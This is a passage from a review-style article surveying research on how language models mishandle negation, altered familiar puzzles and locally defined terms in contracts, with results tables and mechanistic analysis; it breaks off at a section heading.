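| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% | 43.8% | 34.7% | 69.5% |
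| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% | 44.7% | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% | 33.7% | 33.0% | 65.1% |

Within the Gemma family, larger models repeated their answers less often, the reverse of the trend Truong and colleagues found. When a model did change its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city. Models were more likely to repeat answers they had been more confident in, which fits the earlier finding that a strong prior is harder to override.

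Memorised facts can't be the whole cause, though. No model could have learned facts in training about people invented for the test, yet every model repeated its answer more often on SynthWorlds, which asks about such people, than on PopQA. SynthWorlds supplies only 840 of the pairs, so its rates are less certain, but they suggest that a model can get the expected answer from the rest of the prompt once it treats the negated question as the ordinary one.

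People rarely ask what is not the capital of a country, so a model might reasonably take the "not" for a slip, like the clerk's "may". Yoon and colleagues did not ask people the questions, and it's unclear how many would also answer "Madrid".

### How a model gets from "Madrid" to "Paris"

To find out what "not" does inside a model, Yoon and colleagues studied cases in which the model successfully changed its answer. They swapped parts of its internal state between the original and negated questions and measured how far its preference moved from one answer to the other. In Gemma 3 12B, the question "What is not the capital of Spain?" goes through roughly these steps:

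1. **The words "the capital of" pick up the negation.** This happens mainly in layers 8 to 11. Very little information passes directly from "not" to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer.
2. **A general signal reaches the end of the prompt.** In the middle layers, "not" shifts the model's state there in nearly the same direction whatever the question is about. The signal marks the question as negated but doesn't specify another answer.
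3. **Retrieval of "Madrid" weakens.** Some attention heads normally draw on "Spain" to retrieve the capital. In successful cases, the share of one such head's attention that went to words of this kind fell from 36% to 9%.
4. **The model keeps looking for a city.** Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which supports city names in general.
5. **A favourite city moves ahead.** Certain units in the feed-forward networks lower the score of "Madrid" relative to a favoured alternative, such as "Paris".

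When the researchers subtracted the general signal from step 2, Gemma 3 12B returned to its original answer in up to 49% of cases. The signal explains other models' behavior less well. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same subtraction at layer 24 left the rate at about 20%, the same as without intervention.

In this process, the favoured alternative depends on the kind of answer and hardly at all on which answer the model has to avoid. If the favourite is "Paris", it correctly answers "What is not the capital of Spain?", but for "What is not the capital of France?" the same units promote the one city the model should reject. Consistent with this, in 42 of 44 combinations of model and test set, models changed their answer less often when the original answer was also their favourite.

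#### Why the original answer survives

When Gemma 3 12B wrongly repeated its answer, the same changes occurred but were weaker. The attention of the head described in step 3 fell only from 38% to 17%. The model had therefore registered the negation, so the failure was of the second kind. This is stronger evidence than the answers alone could give.

The researchers then strengthened the changes in 606 failed cases. Removing what five heads drew from words such as "Spain" left the original answer in place 95% of the time. Doubling the effect of "not" on 256 feed-forward units lowered this to 59%, and doing both lowered it to 58%. Most failures persisted even with both interventions, so the weakness of these particular changes explains only part of the problem.

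Models are more likely to repeat their original answer after "not" is added to the question when they are more confident in that answer. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the correction fails when the model has strong support for its original answer. But when they measured this support in the question without "not", the relevant heads gave the original answer no more support in failed cases than in successful ones, in any of four models. Support from these heads therefore doesn't explain why confidence predicts repetition.

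*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) also describes models suppressing the original concept and constructing a negated one, but attributes failures mainly to a shortcut in late-layer attention that works against the negation. The paper reports that an intervention called attention sinking reduces the effect. The two explanations could both be true, and in both the model detects "not" before giving the wrong answer.

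### Training a model to correct itself more strongly

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It takes the change that "not" already makes to the model's scores and amplifies it until another answer clearly wins:

target score = original score + β × (score with "not" − original score)

Here β is the smallest value, no less than 1, that puts some other answer ahead of the original by as much as the original led before the negation. An answer the model was confident in therefore needs a larger correction.

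Suppose the logits for the ordinary question are 10 for "Madrid" and 6 for "Paris", a lead of 4. Adding "not" lowers "Madrid" to 8 and raises "Paris" to 7, so the model still answers "Madrid". Multiplying these changes by a β of about 2.67 would put "Paris" ahead by 4, with targets of roughly 4.7 for "Madrid" and 8.7 for "Paris". If "Madrid" had started at 8, a lead of 2, the same changes would need a β of only about 1.33 to put "Paris" ahead by 2.

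Training moves the model's answers to negated questions towards these targets and penalises any change in its answers to ordinary questions. The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B only on PopQA questions and compared this method with standard supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and unlikelihood training. For the first two, the desired response was an answer borrowed from another question of the same kind. Unlikelihood training lowered the probability of the original answer. The table shows results on the five test sets not used in training.

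| Training | Changed its answer | Changed answers of the right kind | Diversity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

Diversity is the share of answers other than the most common one. After supervised fine-tuning, the model relied on a few stock answers. After unlikelihood training or direct preference optimisation, it often gave the wrong kind of answer. ALiT avoided both problems, and the model's average score on four tests of general ability fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%.

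The paper also reports that after ALiT, the model changed its answer in 67.1% of cases where its favourite differed from the original answer and in 40.2% where they matched. No mixture of those two groups can average 85%, so the figures must come from different calculations or contain an error. The main measure also rewards any change of answer, so a model that overreacted to "not" would score well. The experiment covers one model and short questions, so it doesn't show whether the training would help with a prohibition in the middle of a statute.

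### Following a stated meaning of "not"

In a set of rules, "not" can have more than one legitimate meaning. Suppose an applicant is entitled to a grant unless an exclusion applies, and an exclusion applies unless the applicant is entitled. Whether the applicant is entitled depends on how the reader interprets negation.

| Reading | How it works | Is the applicant entitled? |
|---|---|---|
| Negation as failure | A claim is false if every attempt to prove it fails | No answer, because the search goes round forever |
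| Well-founded | A claim can be undefined if it depends on its own negation | Undefined |
| Credulous | A claim holds if at least one consistent account supports it | Yes |
| Sceptical | A claim holds only if every consistent account supports it | No |

In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the reading stated in the prompt. They generated 120 small sets of rules in plain sentences, such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true", and used logic programs to work out the correct answer under each reading. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every item correctly. OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly perfect except under the well-founded reading, where it scored 81% because it often turned "undefined" into "false". Three open-weight models scored between 31% and 74% across the readings.

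The control items, on which all four readings give the same answer, help explain the low scores. Llama3-8B got 78% of these right, but only 30% to 51% when the readings disagreed. DeepSeek-R1 32B fell from 81% to between 35% and 52%. Qwen2.5-coder 32B did about equally well on both kinds of item, so its errors had more to do with general difficulty with the logic.

Bao and colleagues also found that between 47% and 69% of the open models' wrong answers matched the answers those models gave when the prompt stated no reading. This is weak evidence that the models fell back on a default, because with only two or three possible answers, many wrong ones would match by chance.

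A further test separated reading the rules from applying them. The open models translated 44 sets of rules into formal code, and a solver then applied the well-founded reading. Accuracy rose from 59% to 95% for Qwen2.5-coder, from 62% to 89% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 49% to 74% for Llama3-8B. The models could mostly write down where each "not" belonged but had trouble working out what followed from it.

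Claude Sonnet 5 made no errors on this task but repeated its answer on 40% of the negated questions from Yoon and colleagues. Unlike those questions, the rules here are abstract and have no familiar answer, and the model is told in the prompt that the meaning of "not" matters. A perfect score on formal negation therefore doesn't show that a model will correctly handle an unexpected "not" in an ordinary question.

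### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

A model's accuracy can depend on the form of a negation. Hasan and colleagues gave 29 models short inferences about what is probable or certain. In one, the model is told that Savir must be at a party and has to say whether it is "incorrect" or, in another version, "not correct" that Savir will probably be there. The expected answer to both is "no". Across all models, accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix ("incorrect" or "invalid") and 33.6% with the separate word ("not correct" or "not valid").

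The gap was largest for some of the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 78.1% to 20.8%. The lower scores are far below the 50% that guessing would give, so the models were answering a different question fairly consistently. Sonnet answered "yes" 24% of the time with the prefix and 85% of the time with "not".

A barrister who asks a witness "Is it not correct that you were at the party?" expects a "yes" if the witness was there. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. Because of it, many of the supposed errors follow ordinary English usage, and they don't count as prior-driven misreading because the text doesn't clearly say something else. The word "not" also isn't always a problem. In the pooled results, accuracy was 56.5% for "Is it not probable that...?" but 29.2% for "Does it not follow that...?". The researchers turned off step-by-step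 reasoning where they could, so the results mostly describe immediate answers.

### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store. Each model had to agree or disagree with the proposal "He should rob the store" or, in a separate prompt, "He should not rob the store". Elkins and Chun scored disagreement with the second sentence as endorsement of the robbery.

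On this measure, four small open-weight models endorsed the proposed actions 24% of the time when the wording was "should" and 77% when it was "should not". The rate rose from 25% to 34% for American commercial models and fell from 37% to 21% for Chinese models. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), a related audit with the same wordings, reports a rise from 29% to 80% for open models.

The small models disagreed with the "should not" version 77% of the time, so they agreed with it 23% of the time, about as rarely as they agreed with the version without "not". The 77% figure therefore doesn't show that prohibiting an action made the models favor it. They may have ignored "not", as Elkins and Chun interpret the result, or they may have tended to choose "disagree" whatever the sentence was.

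The robbery example favours the second explanation. The small models agreed 52% of the time that the man should rob the store, and never agreed that he should not. If they had ignored "not", the two rates would have been the same. In another dilemma, about a soldier ordered to fire on a building, their endorsement score was 100% with both wordings. This means that they always agreed with "should" and always disagreed with "should not", which is consistent, although the paper describes it as ignoring the negation.

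Two people also read a sample of 198 responses in full. Of the 102 that the scoring had counted as endorsements, 39 did not endorse the action, and in most of those the model reasoned against it. The rate of genuine endorsement under the negated wordings was between 32% and 36% for every group of models, which means much of the apparent difference between groups came from the scoring. In 21 of the 66 responses from small open-weight models, the reasoning contradicted the choice of "agree" or "disagree".

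That contradiction looks like the second kind of failure, since the model can state a position but chooses the wrong label for it. The evidence is limited because the model had to choose a label before giving its reasoning. The choices alone don't show whether the model missed a "not" or tends to choose "disagree" in general.

Hasan and colleagues cite Elkins and Chun's work as showing that models endorse prohibited actions. Elkins and Chun are more careful, noting that they tested models' opinions about proposals, not whether models obey instructions. The repairman's story contains no rule for the model to follow.

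### Negation in clinical notes

Doctors often record what a patient does not have, and software that overlooks the negation can raise an alert over a healthy finding. Burford, Itzkowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Generative AI to Identify Helmet Status Among Patients*, asked ChatGPT-4 to sort 54,569 emergency department notes by whether the patient had worn a helmet. With a simple prompt, it classified 4,072 of the 5,980 patients without a helmet as wearing one. The phrases it misread included "unhelmeted", "w/o helmet" and "not wearing helmet".

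These errors disappeared when the researchers listed every relevant phrase in the prompt, but they returned for about 2,900 patients in three of five sessions with the same prompt. ChatGPT may not have read the notes. It received them as one large data file, and in the successful sessions its output matched a simple text search almost exactly. A badly written search for "helmeted" would also find "unhelmeted". If ChatGPT wrote such a search, the errors are weak evidence about how a language model reads a negated sentence.

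Newer models do much better on radiology reports. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave three models ten worked examples and asked them to delete statements that rule out a finding, such as "no evidence of dissection". They then checked whether the models had deleted 12 alert words, including "fracture" and "tumor", in the right places in 1,200 reports. The F1-score combines the share of deletions that were correct with the share of negated words the model found, and a perfect score is 1.

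| Model | F1-score | Negations missed in sentences | Negations missed in shorthand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.974 | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.957 | 2.6% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.950 | 5.1% | 6.3% |

Shorthand includes forms like "(–) Metastasis", where a single symbol marks the negation. Gemma missed nearly a fifth of these. Much smaller models trained on 4,200 human-labelled reports did slightly better than all three, with F1-scores of up to 0.985.

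This design tests detection directly, and current models usually detect a negation when finding negations is the task. It doesn't test how they would use one while answering another question, such as whether an exception means a medical warning doesn't apply. The models' prior expectations are also weaker here, because about half of the alert words in the test reports appeared in statements to be deleted, making negated findings common, and a model has no memorized answer about whether a particular patient has a fracture.

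### Negation neglect in training

"Negation neglect" is a different problem, in which a model trained on documents that label a claim false learns to treat the claim as true. Suppose a developer trains a model on many articles saying that a rumour about a company moving to Lyon is false. When later asked where the company is, the model answers "Lyon".

Next-word training may be one reason. Each article trains the model to predict "Lyon" after words about the company's move, even if the label "false" appears a few words earlier. The model may learn the association between the company and the city better than it learns the label.

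In a misreading, the negation is in the prompt when the model answers, so a tester can compare the answer with it. In negation neglect, the model answers from what it learned in training, and the training articles are no longer in the prompt. An override rate can't measure this because there is no supplied text to override, so a tester has to ask about the claim before and after training. The remedies also differ, since stronger attention to the prompt can't recover a negation that the prompt doesn't contain.

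The two problems could still combine. Training on articles stating that the company did not move to Lyon could help create a false prior in a model that the company did move. If a user then supplied a similar article, the model would have to follow the "not" despite that prior.

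## Familiar problems with one condition changed

A well-known puzzle usually appears many times in a language model's training data, along with its solution. If someone changes one condition, the rest of the wording still resembles the original, and the model may give the original solution without checking that it fits the new condition.

When one condition of a familiar puzzle is changed, a model may retrieve the old answer or only the old method. Repeating the old answer is a prior-driven misreading, which an override rate counts. Applying the old method can lead to the old answer, a new wrong answer or, by luck, the right one. Most studies of altered puzzles report accuracy, which doesn't separate these outcomes.

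### Riddles with the trick removed

In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that the horse's name is Sunday. Fascendini and colleagues changed the last "Sunday" to "Monday", which leaves nothing to explain, since the day after Sunday is Monday. A model that still answers with the horse's name is giving the memorized answer to the original riddle.

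The researchers made 30 such pairs and gave every riddle ten times to each of nine models, asking for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. The models answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% correctly, compared with 50.5% of the genuine ones. People looked for a trick in about 12% of their answers to altered riddles, while the models did so in about half.

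The cowboy riddle is poorly suited to counting errors because the horse could still be called Sunday in the altered story. The researchers therefore accepted that answer as correct in their main results. Errors are easier to identify in a riddle about three doors. In the original, the first door leads to a fire, the second to an assassin and the third to a lion that hasn't eaten in three years and must be dead. In the altered version, the first room is empty and the lion has gone only three days without food, so the third door is the wrong choice. The models also did much worse on altered riddles when the researchers accepted only the intended answers.

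In 90.8% of the wrong answers to altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick. This isn't an override rate, because a model can invent a new trick instead of repeating the old one. The evidence for memory comes from the recall check described earlier. An increase of one standard deviation in recall was associated with odds ratios of 1.43 for solving the original riddle and 0.76 for solving the altered one. For a model with an even chance of success on each, that would mean a 59% chance on the original and 43% on the altered version.

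| Model | Riddles recalled almost word for word | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
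| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same number of riddles, yet Gemini largely adapted to the changes and Claude did worse than any other model. A model that has memorized a riddle therefore doesn't necessarily repeat its original solution. The study doesn't explain the difference. Fascendini and colleagues state that no model used extended reasoning, in which a model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. But they explicitly turned this off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models on their default settings. If Gemini's default allowed some hidden reasoning, that may have helped it.

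### Puzzles made easy

Removing a riddle's trick changes the kind of thinking it needs, so a model could fail the new version for reasons other than memory of the original. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles". To control for other causes of failure, they then moved some of the unpuzzles to an unfamiliar setting.

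One of the original problems is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to become maroon, the purple and yellow counts must both reach zero, so their difference must be a multiple of 3 from the start. The starting differences between the three counts are 2, 2 and 4, and none is a multiple of 3, so the chameleons can never all become the same colour.

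The unpuzzle changes 13 to 15. Each purple chameleon can now meet a yellow one and both turn maroon, so the whole island can become maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but it used the argument about multiples of 3. It found that this argument no longer ruled out an all-maroon island and concluded that one was possible, which doesn't follow. Grading only the final answer would miss that o1 had reused the familiar puzzle's method.

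All ten models did worse on the unpuzzles than on the originals. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% to 17.5%, and OpenAI's o3 fell from 87.6% to 74.2%. People read the full solutions of eight models. For each model, between 14 and 40 of the 97 solutions (14% to 41%) reproduced the original solution almost exactly and reached a wrong answer. These percentages are closer to an override rate than the drop in accuracy is.

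For the control, the researchers rewrote 64 unpuzzles with the same logic but different wording. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two different teams meet, they switch to the third team. The table shows results for five of the nine models tested on all three versions.

| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
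| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

The new setting raised every model's accuracy by 5 to 19 percentage points. Because the logic was the same, this gain measures the harm done by familiar wording better than the gap between puzzles and unpuzzles does. Gemini 2.0 Flash regained all the accuracy it had lost, but o1 regained only a third. Some of o1's errors must have another cause, since it also failed many easy problems that didn't resemble a famous one.

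### Noticing a condition without applying it

A model that gives the original solution to an altered puzzle may have missed the change, or it may have detected the change and given a reason to disregard it. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both from a set of 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions.

In one puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each walks along an edge in a random direction. Only two of the eight combinations avoid a collision (all clockwise or all anticlockwise), so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", which makes a collision impossible. Three commercial models still answered 3/4. Two of the answers didn't mention the change, while the third included a note interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". The phrase is awkward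 enough to make that reading understandable, and the note let a user see the reinterpretation.

Another model explained the change away with a false claim. Given a version of the three-doors riddle in which the lions hadn't eaten for three days, it said they would be dead or too weak to attack. This claim supported the answer it had retrieved, which depends on the lions being dead.

Six commercial models scored between 29.5% (GPT-4o) and 59.7% (o3) on the altered puzzles, although the best models were nearly perfect on the originals. Some of the errors are debatable because the marking rules count other explanations as wrong even if they are plausible. For example, one puzzle asks how a dog crossed a river without getting any fur wet, and the only accepted answer is that the dog is bald.

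*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured separately whether models noticed a condition and whether they applied it. One of its puzzles alters Fibonacci's rabbit problem, in which each pair of rabbits produces another pair every month once it matures, so the monthly count of pairs runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. The puzzle makes the first pair "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model dismissed that reading as trivial, decided that the rabbits were only temporarily infertile and returned to the Fibonacci sequence.

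To measure noticing, a second language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and judged whether they reflected the altered condition. The researchers then calculated accuracy only for responses that passed this check:

accuracy after noticing = correct responses that reflect the condition ÷ all responses that reflect the condition

On 80 altered puzzles, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B detected the changed condition more often with extended reasoning than without it (96% versus 84%), but when it detected the change, it answered correctly much less often (38% versus 74%). This resembles the failure on negated questions, where a model detected "not" and still gave the original answer.

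### Whether longer reasoning helps

Extended reasoning gives a model more chances to check its solution against the question. The rabbit example shows that a model can also use the extra steps to argue that the question means something else. The clearest evidence of reasoning's effect comes from running the same model with and without it.

Jang and colleagues tested four models on familiar problems with one condition changed. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested two in *Recitation over Reasoning*, using Chinese problems of roughly elementary-school level. In one original problem, two cars set out towards each other from cities 300 km apart, and the model has to work out when they meet. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet. The table gives accuracy on altered problems from both studies.

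| Model | Study | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Jang and colleagues | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | Jang and colleagues | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Jang and colleagues | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jang and colleagues | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yan and colleagues | 26.8% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yan and colleagues | 21.4% | 23.8% |

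Reasoning lowered accuracy sharply in three of the six comparisons and changed it little in the others. All three large drops come from one set of 80 questions based on only ten puzzles, so a few puzzles that models tend to overthink could have strongly affected the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested in both studies, and its accuracy fell sharply in only one.

Jang and colleagues also made Qwen3-32B answer after 2,000 tokens of reasoning. Compared with unrestricted reasoning, this limit raised accuracy from 29.6% to 51.5% on altered questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and lowered it from 72.8% to 28.7% on the original questions. The altered set has only 34 questions, but the opposite effects are too large to attribute to chance. The limit helped when the familiar solution was wrong and hurt when the problem needed long reasoning, and a user usually doesn't know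 in advance which kind of problem they have.

The researchers compared each paragraph of a model's reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, later paragraphs resembled the original solution more than earlier ones did, which fits the previous result. A model can therefore begin with the altered condition and drift away from it, rather than misreading the problem at the start.

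#### Evidence that reasoning models do better

Malek and colleagues conclude that reasoning models handle unpuzzles better than other models, and o3 had the highest score in their study. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared a reasoning model with another model from each of three companies, and the reasoning model scored higher each time. The difference was largest between o3 (59.7%) and GPT-4o (29.5%). Of the 149 altered puzzles, o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o got wrong, and GPT-4o solved three that o3 got wrong.

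However, o3 is newer than GPT-4o and better at many tasks. The result was reversed for the closest pair in the unpuzzle study, where Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 53% of the 64 unpuzzles correctly and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answered 36%. The thinking version also did worse in the new setting, scoring 48% against 70%, so its lower score on the unpuzzles isn't due only to memory of the originals.

More recent work suggests that the benefit depends on when a model rechecks its work. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) includes questions such as 6 + 3 in base 7, where the correct answer is 12 rather than the familiar 9. Rechecking earlier steps improved accuracy on these questions, but by default the models did it too little. They also rechecked too much on simple factual questions, which reduced accuracy. The models' choice of strategy depended more on irrelevant features of the wording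 than on the structure of the problem, which might also be how a model treats an altered riddle as if it were still a riddle.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) describes a similar split. Reasoning models recovered from errors two to three times as often as ordinary models on some tasks that reward step-by-step computation, but the ordinary models scored higher on a test that mainly rewards recognising patterns.

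#### Results from 2026

More reasoning also makes some newer models less sensitive to wording in general. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 attempted ordering problems presented in two equivalent ways. Raising its reasoning effort from none to low increased its consistency across the two versions by 16.8 percentage points. Even at high effort, though, it scored 94% on one version of the longest problems and 65% on the other.

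Reasoning doesn't remove the advantage of familiar material. Tighidet and colleagues compared two versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B on their matched real and invented passages. The reasoning version scored 15.0 points higher than the other on questions about the real passages and 12.6 points higher on questions about the invented ones, so the gap between them widened slightly. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the gap was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and about 4.4 at medium and high effort.

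Higher effort can also make a model fail problems it would otherwise solve. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), each of eight models failed some computer tasks at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. The researchers ran each setting once, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

There is little direct evidence from 2026 on altered puzzles. *GIM* (2026), a set of difficult test problems, includes a version of the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river that adds weight limits and a dove that provides 5 kg of lift. Four leading models at their highest reasoning settings averaged 0.80 out of 1 on it. Three of them, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also tested in the riddle study. However, results from one puzzle with partial credit can't establish whether reasoning would have helped Claude on the altered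 riddles.

The harmful effect of reasoning is therefore well documented only for some models from 2025. None of these studies tested the models released in autumn 2026 on altered puzzles with reasoning turned on and off. Repeating the 30 riddle pairs with those models in both modes would be a simple way to find out whether reasoning harms them too. It would also be useful to record whether each response mentions the change, since models that reasoned before summarizing sometimes objected openly to what a text said instead of silently reversing it.

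### Whether the model is correcting a typing error

A solver who knows the chameleon puzzle could reasonably take "15 purple" for a misprint of "13 purple". The earlier calculation about the clerk showed that this kind of guess can be rational. On this view, the model correctly parses the question as written but answers the one it infers the user intended.

Moving a puzzle to a new setting doesn't resolve this objection. A model that hasn't memorised a puzzle about football fans has no reason to treat the wording of one as a misprint, so its accuracy would rise under either explanation. The human results don't resolve the objection either, because most participants didn't know the original riddles.

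The size of the change is more informative. The cowboy riddle differs by one word, which could be a slip. Another riddle, whose answer is a map, originally described something with cities but no houses, forests but no trees, and water but no fish. The altered version has "cities, houses, forests, trees, water, and fish". No ordinary typing error removes all three contrasts. Fascendini and colleagues don't report results for each riddle, so readers can't check whether models did better when the change was too large to be a slip.

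They also reply that calling the behaviour rational inference doesn't change their conclusion, because the models still didn't assess whether the question needed a trick. That fairly describes the wrong answers, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether a model assessed the wording and then rejected it.

Telling the model that the wording is correct tests the objection directly. Yan and colleagues told models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that they should follow the problems' literal meaning. Without this instruction, average accuracy across 25 model configurations was 73% on the original problems and 21% on the altered ones. With it, accuracy on the altered problems rose only to 26%. The largest gain was for o1, from 30% to 41%.

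Models treating the changed conditions as misprints can therefore explain only a small part of that drop, unless they did so despite the instruction. Memory may not explain all of the rest, because the altered problems may also be harder. They require different solutions from the originals, and 32 of the 158 have no solution, which models rarely pointed out. The study did not test the altered problems in an unfamiliar setting, which would have shown how hard they are in themselves.

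Jang and colleagues tried three hints stating that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model should follow it as written. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered AIME questions rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.6%, still far below its 72.8% on the originals.

Some models do treat a statement as a possible misprint, but they can do so unreasonably. One puzzle from Jang and colleagues states explicitly that it is not the Tower of Hanoi, the classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A reasoning model treated this statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

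## Applying legal and clinical rules when definitions, amendments or patient facts change the result

Suppose the legislature amends the section on licensed firms so that "firm" in that section includes a person who trades alone. A sole trader asks whether the agency has to list her business. A model could quote the definition correctly and still answer no, because it applies the meaning of "firm" it learned in training, which doesn't usually cover one person.

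Applying a rule requires using the version in force, giving its terms their defined meanings and checking its conditions against the facts of the case. At each step, a model may have a familiar alternative available, such as the repealed version, a term's ordinary meaning or a well-known warning about a drug.

Several tests of legal and medical rules leave the definition, statute or guideline out of the prompt. The model has no rule text to misread, so the error rates do not measure how often it replaces a rule's actual wording with what it expects. These tests are still useful because they measure the existing expectations that a supplied rule would have to overcome.

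### Words that a document defines for itself

One distribution agreement defines "Trademarks" as only the names in its Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. If another company uses a confusingly similar name that isn't in the exhibit, the definition implies that the distributor doesn't have to report it. GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, got this wrong when given only the reporting clause, but got it right when also given the definition.

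Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, took this example from a collection of commercial contracts. They also invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group to control what each term meant. Some terms were common words with new meanings, some were made-up words, and some kept their usual meanings. A language model drafted the multiple-choice questions and the answer keys.

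The researchers first tested whether models can follow a definition stated in the prompt, which is the study's most direct measure of misreading. On 1,244 human-written questions that give a word a new meaning, GPT-5.6-terra followed the new meaning 95.0% of the time, GPT-6-astra 99.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0%. When the researchers removed the new definition, the two OpenAI models used the ordinary meaning on about 98% of the questions, so they had followed the new definitions despite a strong prior for the ordinary ones.

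The main experiment withheld the local definition and then supplied different kinds of help. The table shows the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash on 761 questions about the invented vocabularies.

| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | Errors corrected | Correct answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.9% | – | – |
| The source's definition | 96.6% | 209 | 6 |
| The model's own explanation of the term | 70.8% | 86 | 79 |

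For the last row, DeepSeek explained the term without seeing the source. Because the explanation relied only on DeepSeek's existing associations with the word, it corrected some answers but made almost as many correct ones wrong. When a model wrote the explanation from the source, accuracy was 94.9%, nearly as high as with the definition itself.

The definition could have helped merely by sharing words with the correct option, so Wu and Xiao looked at 180 questions in which word overlap with the added notes didn't single out any option. Accuracy on these questions rose from 61.7% to 91.1% with the definition and fell to 54.4% with the model's own explanation.

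Without a definition, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44.2% of questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 25.3% for nonce words and 14.8% for words with their usual meaning. For GPT-6-astra, the rates were 36.5%, 12.7% and 4.2%. The model lacks the definition it needs for both redefined and nonce words, so the difference between their error rates, about 19 points for DeepSeek and 24 for GPT-6-astra, roughly estimates the additional errors caused by a familiar meaning.

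#### Errors that repeat

Wu and Xiao call an error stable if a model gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked the question. DeepSeek V4 Flash first gave its most probable answer to each of the 761 questions, then gave ten more answers with some randomness. Its first answer was wrong on 229 questions. On 93 of these (41%), all ten later answers repeated the mistake. A majority vote among the ten was still wrong on 142 of the 229 (62%).

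A common check for errors, asking the same question several times and distrusting the answer if the replies disagree, hardly worked when common words were redefined. Disagreement scored 0.56 and the model's stated confidence scored 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every wrong answer ranks above every right one. Other models also made many of the same mistakes. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly answered 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra missed, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated.

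A badly written question can also make a model give the same wrong answer each time, so repetition alone doesn't prove that a familiar meaning caused the error. Majority voting failed to correct 65% of the errors on redefined words, compared with 43% of the errors on words with their usual meaning, so the familiar meaning probably accounts for part of the repetition.

#### Definitions in real contracts

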